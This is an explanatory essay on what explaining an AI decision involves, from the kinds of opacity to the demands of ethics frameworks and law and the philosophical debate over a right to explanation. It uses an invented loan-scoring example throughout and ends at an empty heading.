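# Explaining AI decisions: what ethics frameworks and law require, and what a clear explanation must contain

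## What it means to explain an AI decision

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of how and why an organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) reached a decision about someone. Banks use AI systems to judge who can have credit, governments use them to allocate healthcare and welfare, and some American courts have consulted them before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. The person the decision is about, whom lawyers call the affected person, often learns only the result. Over the past decade, legislators, expert groups and companies have promised such people a clear explanation, but they have not agreed on what it must contain.

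*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines explaining as communicating information that lets a particular audience reach a justified understanding of something. The understanding must be justified because a confident false story can make people feel they understand just as well as a true one can. The audience matters because understanding depends on what people want to do and what they already know. Someone who wants to copy a Lego castle needs the building steps, and an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a borrower. Nobody can therefore judge whether an explanation is good from its text alone.

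### How a system learns a decision rule

A lender might have records of several thousand old loans, each containing facts from the application form and whether the borrower later repaid. A learning program starts with a formula whose numbers are little better than guesses. It predicts the outcome of each old loan, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this many times. Methods vary considerably in their details, but the result is a rule, called a model, that fits the past loans reasonably well. The lender then enters a new application, and the model returns a score.

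An invented example is small enough to check by hand. The lender's model is:

Score = 30 + monthly income in hundreds of euros + 2 × years at the address − 15 × late payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has lived at the same address for 3 years and has 1 late payment on file:

30 + 20 + 6 − 15 = 41

The lender refuses the loan.

These numbers are invented, and real models can be much larger. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on its inspections, describes car-loan companies' scoring models, some of which used more than a thousand variables. Examiners warned that so many inputs make it hard to monitor whether any of them, alone or together, stand in for race, sex or another characteristic that lenders may not use. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*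 (Górski, 2026) reports that banks tend to settle for simpler models that are accurate enough.

The toy formula depends on both data and human choices. The weights (2 points for each year, minus 15 for each late payment) came from the old loans. Somebody at the lender chose the pass mark of 60, weighing the business lost by refusing good borrowers against the cost of bad loans. Somebody also chose which facts to collect. Human conduct affects the loan records too. If staff had logged late payments strictly for some customers and let others off, the formula would reflect that unequal treatment. Müller (2025) makes the general point in *Deep opacity and AI* that a program which learns from biased data will reproduce the bias.

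### Why the result can be hard to follow

Researchers call a system opaque when people cannot see how it gets from its inputs to its result. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the gap between people who write code and people who do not, and the way machine learning works at scale. She separated them because different forms of opacity need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) keeps this reasoning and extends her list from algorithms to the institutions that govern AI.

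If the lender in the example treats its formula as a trade secret, the applicant cannot see how the decision was made, even though the formula is simple arithmetic. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", meaning that the institution could find out the reasons and pass them on but does not, so disclosure would fix the problem.

If the lender publishes the formula on its website, some applicants will work out their own score. Others will not understand the weights, and would understand even less of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for turning facts such as age and income into a probability. These applicants need someone to explain the formula in plain language, and publishing more of the technical detail will not help them.

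If the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, a model with layers of adjustable numbers, often millions of them, its own engineers could print out every number and still not understand the decision. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people competent to understand such a machine in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to examine. Size is only part of the difficulty, according to Lazar, because the relationships a model learns need not be smooth. As income rises, a score might climb, drop suddenly and climb again, for no reason that anyone would have thought of. The lender can either use a simpler model or add a second tool that approximates the network, but the approximation may be wrong.

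Müller also describes a "deep" opacity, in which even experts cannot possibly know what a system might do. This seems to matter most for promises about the future, such as a guarantee that data will stay anonymous. A lender explaining one refusal at least has fixed inputs and a fixed result, and can run the case again.

Unclear data origins are an obstacle that doesn't fit neatly into Burrell's list. The formula doesn't show who recorded the applicant's late payment, or whether it was really theirs. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, treat the trade in consumer data as a separate transparency problem because it obscures where the data came from. For someone with a wrong entry on file, this may be the most important problem.

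### Transparency, explainability and understanding

Writers use the same few terms for explaining AI in incompatible ways. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards body NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for organisations adopting AI, reverses the last two, using "interpretability" for how and "explainability" for why. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of fifteen people from industry and academia took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, regardless of its output in a given case. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the technical field, notes the lack of consensus and then uses "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.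 Anyone who finds one of these terms in a contract or policy therefore has to check what the writer meant by it.

Transparency means making information about an AI system, its data, its makers or its use available to someone. It is the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines. Larsson and Heintz want it to cover the whole arrangement of data, people and markets around an algorithm. They also suggest that the word is appealing partly because of an old metaphor that equates knowing with seeing, which makes more visibility sound like more knowledge. NIST cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

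A system is explainable if someone can account for its decisions in terms that a given person can follow. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, illustrate the difference with a linear formula. A reasonably skilled user can see how the data lead to the result, so the formula is interpretable. But its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, so in their view the formula becomes explainable only with the help of a technique that communicates the relevant weights intelligibly. The same is true of the loan formula. Nobody can follow a neural network's calculation, but a lender can attach a technique that produces some account of each result.

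An explanation is understandable if the person who receives it grasps it and can use it. Inspecting the model or the explanation's text can't establish this, so someone has to test the explanation on people. A lender could publish its formula, choose an interpretable model and enclose a plain-English explanation, and applicants might still misread it.

Some of the friction between lawyers and computer scientists comes from their different uses of the word "transparency". According to Gyevnar and colleagues, technical researchers treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a quality of the dealings between a system and its users, developers, owners and wider society. An engineer who makes a model interpretable may therefore believe the job is finished, while a lawyer would think most of the work remains.

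### The system and the single decision

A system explanation describes how a system works in general, and a decision explanation describes why it gave one particular result. In a dispute over European data protection law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguished explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions". Technical writers make nearly the same distinction when they contrast global explanations with local ones.

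For the loan, the system explanation is the formula, the pass mark and some account of the records behind them. It is the same for every applicant, and the lender could provide it before anyone applies. The lender can give the decision explanation only after making a decision. For this applicant, it is that an income of 2,000 euros, 3 years at the address and 1 late payment gave a score of 41, which is 19 points below the pass mark.

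An applicant who has the system explanation and a copy of their own file can work out the reasons for their own decision when the formula is this short, but not when it has a thousand inputs. General statements about the model may even mislead them. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decides a particular application. An applicant who knew only the overall weights might try to earn more.

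### What "why?" can ask

An applicant who asks why the loan was refused may be asking what caused the score of 41. The answer is then that someone typed in an income, a credit file supplied a late payment, and a computer ran a certain version of the formula. The applicant may also be asking for the reason under the lender's rule, which is that applicants who score below 60 do not get loans and that a late payment lowers the score by 15 points.

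The applicant may also want to know whether the rule is justified. It counts a short stay at an address against people, and young people and tenants move more often. Past loans may show that borrowers who moved less repaid more reliably, but neither that record nor the formula shows whether it is fair to score a new applicant this way.

In the toy example, the cause of the decision matches the lender's reason if the data are right and the computer does the sum correctly. In a neural network, the causes are millions of multiplications, and there may be no stated rule that gives the reason, so someone has to reconstruct it.

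Müller thinks people who ask why their credit card application was rejected want a justification in terms of reasons as well as a causal account. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a justification includes an explanation, which identifies the main factors behind a decision, and adds why the decision is right and just. Górski goes furthest, arguing that technical explanations alone fail consumers and that lenders owe them a justification. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, rather than a description of brain activity, and Górski thinks a bank should supply something similar.

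The comparison works up to a point. An appeal court can assess a judge's published reasons on their merits, whatever the judge was actually thinking. In the loan case, though, the formula made the decision, and the lender could later write a good justification that has nothing to do with it. Suppose the late payment was made by someone else with the same name. The lender may have excellent reasons for counting late payments, but taking 15 points off this applicant is still a mistake, and only the causal history would reveal it. Górski does include the facts of the case in a proper justification, so the disagreement with technical explanation may be narrower than it first sounds.

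Lazar approaches the same problem from political philosophy. Lazar uses the term "mere justification" for an account that shows a decision was permissible but omits how the powerful reached it and whether they had the authority to make it. People may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified.

Lazar argues that an institution can explain a decision without looking into anyone's mind, by showing what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide. A lender can do this for a decision it made by computer too. This seems a stronger reply than Müller's to the objection that humans often make up their reasons afterwards, so it looks unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. Müller partly accepts the objection, saying that people ask only for "justification to an extent", and that the extent rises with the stakes.

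It can do so only if it kept the records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one wrote down. For the loan, the lender would have to keep the applicant's data as they stood when the decision was made, the version of the formula it used, and the evidence behind the choice to count years at an address.

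## What ethics frameworks ask for

Most promises to explain AI decisions appear in non-binding documents, such as lists of principles, guidelines and voluntary standards. Governments consult these documents when they write rules, so the wording can still affect the explanation a rejected applicant receives. Anyone following them needs to know who must explain what, to whom and when, but few of them specify all four.

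### A shared word with several meanings

The best-known evidence of worldwide agreement on transparency comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who found it in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came next, with 68.

No database of such guidelines existed, so the three researchers built their collection by hand. They searched four web pages that list guidelines, followed the results of six Google searches, checked the references in the documents they found, and added new publications until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags under eleven principles.

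The documents agree less than this grouping suggests. The researchers put eight tags under transparency: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A company that promised to disclose its use of AI therefore counted the same as an authority that wanted plain-language reasons for every refusal. At most 73 documents called for explanations of individual decisions, and the true number is probably much lower. Demands that people be able to challenge a decision were counted under justice and fairness instead.

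Much of the article by Jobin and colleagues concerns disagreements among the guidelines. Different guidelines called for disclosure of source code, data use, a system's limitations, its possible impact, and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

The collection also leans towards rich countries. American and British bodies issued 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country appears in its own right. A later count, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), also ranks transparency first across 13 European and 8 Asian countries and territories. This suggests the emphasis isn't just American and British, but a word count can't show that people mean the same thing by "transparency".

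In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed an ethical framework called *AI4People*. They compared earlier sets of principles and found the same concern called "transparency" in one, "accountability" in another and "intelligibility" in a third. They merged these into "explicability", which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability). For the invented loan, an applicant would need to learn both the formula and who chose the pass mark of 60. Philosophers still argue over whether explicability is a principle in its own right, and *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes it as an umbrella for many ideas from ethics and computer science.

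Clear distinctions between transparency, explainability, interpretability and explicability have not been adopted everywhere. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (2026) reviewed 33 papers, and the 29 that discussed any of these concepts did not clearly separate them.

### Who explains, and to whom

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission, list transparency as one of seven requirements. Transparency covers traceability (records that let someone trace a decision back to its data and model), explainability, and open communication about a system's limits. Larsson and Heintz (Heintz was a member of the expert group) note that this is broader than the technical field of explainable AI, which concentrates on the model.

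The group turned its guidelines into self-assessment questions for organisations in the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). According to the introduction to the part on explainability, organisations must, "to the extent possible", explain AI-driven decisions to the people directly and indirectly affected, who must also understand the decisions well enough to contest them. The two questions that follow cover only users: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to them, and whether it continuously surveys them to find out if they understand.

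"Users" is an unfortunate choice of word because the glossary defines a user as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, such as a system administrator or software professional. People affected by a system, such as someone whose benefits depend on it, have a separate entry under "subject". By these definitions, the lender's users are its loan officers and technical staff. The lender could brief them thoroughly, survey them every month, answer yes to both questions, and still send the applicant a one-line refusal. Given their introduction, the drafters almost certainly did not intend this, but staff filling in a checklist answer the questions as written.

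The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is better worded. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It gives the task to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in a system's life cycle, including the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make or support decisions. The information should go to "those affected" and, for some of it, "those adversely affected", and a refused applicant belongs to both groups.

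Each AI actor should act according to its role, but the OECD's transparency principle does not specify which role includes writing to the applicant. If the lender had bought its formula from a software company, each could reasonably expect the other to explain the decision. The OECD's due diligence guidance for businesses covers companies that only use AI as well as those that build it or supply inputs.

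UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went further in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is the most concrete of these frameworks about what an individual can do. It says people should know when an AI system has made or informed a decision, and should then be able to request an explanation from the company or public body concerned. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should have access to the reasons for it and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

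The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it. For AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, those states must have measures to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision. Because the duty falls on governments, the loan applicant could not rely on the treaty directly against the lender and would need national rules that implement it.

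*IEEE P7001* describes a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The draft names five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale of transparency levels, so a system may rate well for an investigator who can read its logs but poorly for a bystander. The requirements include information about how a system works in general and, more ambitiously, a way for it to answer "why?" questions.

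The IEEE adopted the standard as 7001-2021. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (2024) followed its specifications for non-experts and bystanders in an experiment with a service robot. The robot gave more and better information and gestured as it spoke, and signs were put up in the room.

These audience categories fit a robot better than a loan decision. A pedestrian beside a delivery robot is obviously a bystander. A loan applicant who fills in the lender's online form might count as a user, but one who applies at a branch would presumably belong to the general public, whose needs are rather different from those of someone who has just been refused a loan.

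### What the explanation has to contain

The OECD gives the fullest list of what an explanation should contain. It says AI actors should give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do, and make people aware when they are dealing with one. "Where feasible and useful", AI actors should provide plain information on the sources of the data and on the factors, processes or logic behind a result, so that those affected can understand it. They should also give people who are worse off because of a result information that lets them challenge it.

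This wording dates from May 2024, when the OECD revised the 2019 version and moved the plain information about factors and logic from the clause on challenging a result to the clause on understanding one. The clause on challenges therefore no longer lists what a challenger needs. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the move the other way round, which does not match the official text. The OECD's 2026 copy records no later revision.

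The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, lists quite different explanations that organisations "may consider" giving: the main factors; the determinant factors; the data, logic or algorithm behind the result; or the reason why a similar-looking case turned out differently. For the loan, the main factors are income, time at the address and late payments. A comparison might be that another applicant with the same income, 5 years at the address and no late payments scores exactly 60 and gets the loan.

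The OECD leaves the choice open because reducing a model to the few variables a person can follow may make it less accurate. Explaining may also endanger privacy or security, and the cost is hardest for small companies to bear. For similar reasons, the OECD does not generally expect organisations to publish source code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and are often too technical to help anyone understand a result. UNESCO's Recommendation allows that serious threats to human rights may require organisations to share code or datasets. The two positions are compatible in principle, since one concerns the general case and the other an exception, but a lender and a campaigner who disagree about disclosure could each cite one in support.

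UNESCO also addresses when an explanation should be given, which is unusual. A meaningful explanation should come with the decision itself if the effect on the person is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. A refused loan is a borderline case. The lender could argue that the effect is temporary because the applicant can apply again next year, but the flat the applicant wanted to buy could be gone by then.

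The US standards body NIST (2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI systems. "Explanation" means that a system gives evidence or reasons for its results and processes. "Meaningful" means that individual users can understand the explanation. "Explanation accuracy" means that the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the result, which researchers also call faithfulness. The other texts mostly leave this requirement implicit. "Knowledge limits" means that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

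NIST makes accuracy a separate principle, which rules out a clear, friendly letter that gives the wrong reasons. The words "plain" and "meaningful" alone would permit such a letter. NIST's wording is weaker on responsibility because it assigns the explanation to the system, which can't answer a complaint.

| Framework | Who explains | To whom | What | When and in what form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
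| *AI4People* | The definition names no one | The definition names no one | How the system works and who is responsible for that | Left open |
| *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* | The organisation assessing itself | "Users" in the questions, affected people in the introduction | The system's decisions | No time given; the organisation surveys users' understanding |
| OECD | AI actors, according to their roles | People affected, especially adversely | Data sources, factors, processes or logic; information for a challenge | No time given; plain and easy to understand |
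| UNESCO Recommendation | AI actors and public bodies | People whom a decision affects | That AI was involved; the reasons for the decision | With the decision if the effects are serious or lasting, otherwise on request |
| *IEEE P7001* | The system or the people who supply it | Five audiences | From general workings to answers to "why?" | According to the level for each audience |
| NIST | The system | Individual users | Evidence or reasons that match the actual process | No time given; understandable to the user |
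| Council of Europe convention | States make sure that someone does | Affected people and authorised bodies | Enough to contest a decision | No time given |

### Which demands an auditor could check

Some of the demands in these texts would be easy for an auditor to check at the lender. The OECD calls for the sources of the data, which the auditor can check by comparing the letter with the inputs to the formula. If the letter mentions the application form but leaves out the credit file, the lender has not met this demand. UNESCO calls for a designated member of staff with the power to correct a decision, and the auditor can check whether the lender has one. One question on the assessment list is whether an organisation can trace a decision back to the data and the model or rules behind it. To check this, the auditor could pick ten old refusals and ask the lender to reproduce the scores.

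Other demands set no standard that the auditor can check the letter against. The OECD asks for information "appropriate to the context", and UNESCO asks for a level of transparency that suits the context and impact, but neither says who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the lender will. The qualifier "where feasible and useful" is worse, because the lender can judge both and has an interest in the answer.

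The word "feasible" also creates an awkward incentive. A lender that switches from a one-line formula to a neural network can more plausibly claim that it can't explain its decisions, so choosing the more opaque model lightens its duty. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* makes a similar exception. It accepts that explaining why a model produced a result isn't always possible, and in such cases it allows traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's abilities to replace an explanation, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. UNESCO's text, by contrast, notes that a lack of transparency can limit where AI systems may legally be used. On that view, a lender that can't explain its model might have to stop using it for loans.

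The vague wording can be defended, because the same principle has to cover both a film recommendation and a decision about someone's benefits. Any fixed list of contents would be too long for the first or too short for the second. But somebody then has to turn the principle into specific duties, and different people will do it differently. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules around the world, shows governments with the same concerns about transparency choosing different requirements. The IEEE standard was meant to avoid such differences by treating transparency as a property that people can measure and test, and by defining each level.

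Words such as "understandable" fall in between. The lender can test whether applicants understand a letter, but none of these texts sets a pass mark. The assessment list comes closest with its question about surveys, but a lender could truthfully answer that it had carried one out even if the survey showed that only one person in ten understood.

It would be a mistake to drop the demands that are hard to check. An auditor can confirm a list of data sources in minutes, but the list may tell the applicant very little. Finding out whether the applicant can challenge the decision takes much longer, but it matters far more.

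### Two explanations of one refusal

A lender that followed the OECD's principle might write to the applicant like this:

> An automated scoring system assessed your application, and we have refused the loan. The system used your application form and your credit file. It considered your income, your time at your present address and your late payments. A higher income and a longer time at your address raise the score, and late payments lower it. If you think any of this information is wrong, you can write to our complaints team, who can correct it and look at your application again.

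The letter covers the use of an automated system, the data sources, the factors, the general logic and how to challenge the decision. It contains no numbers, and the principle does not clearly require any.

A lender that started from NIST's four principles would more naturally set out the calculation:

> You scored 41 points and needed 60. Every applicant starts with 30. Your monthly income of 2,000 euros added 20 points, your 3 years at your address added 6, and your 1 late payment took away 15.

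Anyone can check that this matches what the formula did. A vaguer letter could also be accurate, so NIST does not strictly require the lender to give figures, but its requirement that an explanation reflect the system's process encourages the lender to do so. Before writing, the lender would also need to check that the formula was suitable for this applicant. If the old loans behind the formula had all gone to salaried employees and the applicant was self-employed, the lender should not rely on the score at all under the principle of knowledge limits.

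Suppose again that the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant with the OECD letter knows that the entry came from the credit file and where to complain. They might spend weeks getting it removed and then learn that the corrected score is 56 and the lender still refuses. The applicant with the NIST letter could work out beforehand that the correction wouldn't change the decision, but wouldn't know from the letter where the late payment came from or whom to ask about it.

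## When an explanation is owed

Both letters assume that the lender owes the applicant an explanation. The frameworks list explicability or transparency among their principles and mostly take the duty for granted. Philosophers have debated it more closely. Some defend a right to explanation, while others think the duty covers far fewer decisions than the guidelines suggest, or that it has little to do with AI.

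### Looking after one's own interests

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh gives the most developed argument for a duty to explain. She holds that a right limits what people in power may do, and that a proposed right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to tell decision-makers what the rules should be, plan their lives around the rules that exist, and get mistakes corrected. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this, because nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court. Washington, D.C. used a complex proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.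 In Vredenburgh's account, an institution owes explanations only if it has power over people and they can't reasonably avoid it. A private lender can meet this test if ordinary life plans depend on credit.

People can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation if they have evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint, although no employer had explained anything. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that they lost a job because of a poor credit score probably won't know what the employer took the score to indicate, or that it may be a bad indicator,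 so they need the employer's reasons for using it.

The cost test is harder to pass, because a short, general explanation may be too crude to help anyone, while one tailored to each person may cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people only the main rules, the reasons for them, and information about what generally leads to a good outcome, along with free experts to help them use this information. Her example is an Australian system that sent welfare claimants debt notices after spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so this method miscalculated their debts. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could challenge their notices without a detailed account of their own case.

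On Vredenburgh's view, the lender would have to say why years at an address count, which neither letter does, but it could leave out the score of 41. She would ask for more personal detail in a society where a refused loan does more harm, and less where lenders use many different models, because an applicant refused by one lender could try another.

This argument depends heavily on the free experts, and somebody has to pay for them. Vredenburgh points out that laws already require reasons in areas such as employment and credit. That shows institutions can bear some such costs, but not that the benefits justify them in every case. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They accept that explanations sometimes matter but consider a general right often unnecessary, unworkable or badly targeted.

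### Respect and the ability to contest

A simpler argument is that giving people reasons respects them as capable of understanding a decision and disagreeing with it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) allow that transparency can have democratic value in itself, as a "right to know", even when it doesn't help anyone overturn a decision. But in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) conclude that appeals to dignity and autonomy can't fully address the worries about automated decisions.

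People may feel respected by an explanation that contains no information. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people asked to cut into a queue for a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" made others more willing to let them in, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. Respect may be a good reason for the lender to give an explanation, but it offers little guidance on what the letter should contain.

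A more specific argument for explanation is that nobody can properly appeal a decision without knowing its basis. If the late payment belongs to someone else, the applicant can't object until they learn that it counted. Lazar argues more generally that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. European law also links explanations to a right to contest decisions.

This argument applies to fewer cases than Vredenburgh's. An applicant whose data are all correct may have nothing to contest but still want to know how to qualify next year. One person's letter also can't reveal much about discrimination, which may only appear when someone compares thousands of decisions. Courts applying US discrimination law therefore look for statistical patterns and ask employers to justify their practices when they find one.

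### The decision or the machine

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that an action needs an explanation when it could harm someone, whoever or whatever performs it. A loan refusal therefore needs an explanation whether or not AI made the decision. Robbins would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, and nobody would conclude from this that children in general must be explicable.

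A principle that all AI must be explicable would therefore require explanations where none is needed. When a bank's algorithm flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm the payment. Another algorithm checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it.

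That last step is doubtful. Robbins mentions the concern that operators might stop suspecting a cardiac arrest unless the algorithm detects one, and a missed case could then do harm. His example of an algorithm that checks moles for cancer has a similar problem. He says a malignant result leads only to a biopsy, but a patient whose mole the algorithm wrongly classifies as harmless may never get one.

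Robbins also argues that machine learning is unnecessary for decisions that do need explaining. To judge an algorithm's reasons, a person must know which reasons are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write the rules by hand. Robbins would therefore keep machine learning for decisions that need no explanation and use hand-written rules for loans.

This argument is too hasty. The hypothetical lender could decide in advance that income, time at an address and late payments are acceptable factors, and still need machine learning to work out how much weight to give each. People can also reject a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. Robbins imagines an algorithm that refuses someone a loan for being short and living in a mainly dark-skinned neighbourhood, and any loan officer could reject those reasons.

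Robbins also takes a narrower view than Vredenburgh of who should get the explanation. For him, its main purpose is to keep a human in control, so it should go to the person using the algorithm. An applicant told that their debts were too high for their income can't easily tell whether the lender was right to count this against them. Robbins accepts that applicants may need explanations for other purposes, such as correcting errors.

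### Whether machines face a higher standard

Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to demanding more from machines than from people, whose decisions are often opaque too. A loan officer may form an impression in the first few seconds and favour a well-dressed applicant over an unshaven one. Prejudicial publicity seems to affect judges and jurors similarly. People also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, often without realising it.

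If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a home, that reason explains her decision without any mention of neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give explanations at the same level, stating, for example, which factors counted and how heavily. They criticise a UK House of Lords committee for suggesting in 2018 that organisations might have to delay using neural networks for decisions with a substantial impact on people until the systems could fully explain them. In their view, the standard for explanations should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.

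Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this settles the matter. People are opaque in familiar and fairly uniform ways, whereas AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change fast. Their hidden workings may therefore go wrong in ways nobody thinks to look for. Some of the people Hill has in mind fear catastrophe, but the argument also applies to discrimination. Most people can guess how a prejudiced loan officer might behave, but a model might disadvantage the same applicants in a new way and produce plausible reasons for it.

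This is a good argument for testing new systems more thoroughly than experienced staff. It is less clear that applicants should get longer letters, since plausible reasons that hide a problem in a short letter will also hide it in a long one.

### When the rule makes no sense as a reason

Zerilli and colleagues would be fairly content with a list of factors and weights, but Selbst and Barocas explain why that may not be enough. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect them, so they need a usable description of those rules. A model is "nonintuitive" if people can understand its rules but can't see why the relationships behind them should hold. In that case, they need an account of why the rules are what they are.

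Suppose the old loans showed that people who apply late at night repay less often, and the lender's formula counted the hour of application instead of years at the address. The applicant gets the same 6 points, so the score is still 41. The lender could publish the whole formula and the applicant could redo the sum, but both might still have no idea why the hour matters.

When a lending rule uses income, people supply the missing reason themselves, because they can see how earning more helps someone repay. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a rule to a judgment of it. Intuition can identify obviously good and bad rules, but machine learning is often most valuable when it finds patterns nobody would have imagined, which are strange but not clearly right or wrong.

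Their remedy is to look at records of how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. These records could show whether the lender checked that the night-time pattern was more than a quirk of its data. But the applicant might still not get a reason they could accept, because careful developers can adopt an unfair rule.

Vredenburgh's proposal has the same problem. She wants institutions to give the reasons for their rules, but a lender's only reason may be that similar people repaid less often.

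### Using a model that people can follow

A lender with an inscrutable model can sometimes replace it with an interpretable one. In a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. Rudin's reason is that a second model built to explain an opaque one can't match it perfectly, because if it did, the lender could use the second model and drop the first. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the applicant can't tell which.

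Rudin rejects the usual objection that simpler models are less accurate, for data in which each column already means something, such as income or age. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts.

Others are less optimistic about the accuracy of interpretable models. Zerilli and colleagues say that deep networks tend to outperform more inspectable methods. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations added to opaque models, calling such explanations "fool's gold". But they warn that choosing an interpretable model can mean accepting lower accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere.

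The kind of data probably explains much of this disagreement. Neural networks are much better than simple formulas at recognising images and speech. But loan records are tables, and for tables the evidence is closer to Rudin's view. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared methods on 45 tabular datasets and found that combinations of many decision trees still beat neural networks on medium-sized data. This result shows that a lender may not need a neural network, but it doesn't show that a simple formula would be accurate enough, because a combination of hundreds of trees is also hard to follow.

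Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability more directly in 2025. They compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. A generalised additive model adds up a separate score for each factor, as the loan formula does, but each score can follow a curve.

That doesn't settle the matter for every lender. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, clearly beat earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The invented lender, with its several thousand old loans, falls in that range. It would have to test both kinds of model on its own records. If the opaque one was slightly more accurate, someone would have to decide whether a few more correct decisions were worth losing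 a rule that people can check.

Rudin's proposal also leaves Selbst and Barocas's problem where it was. A formula that counts the hour of the application is perfectly interpretable.

### Medicine and the Microsoft study

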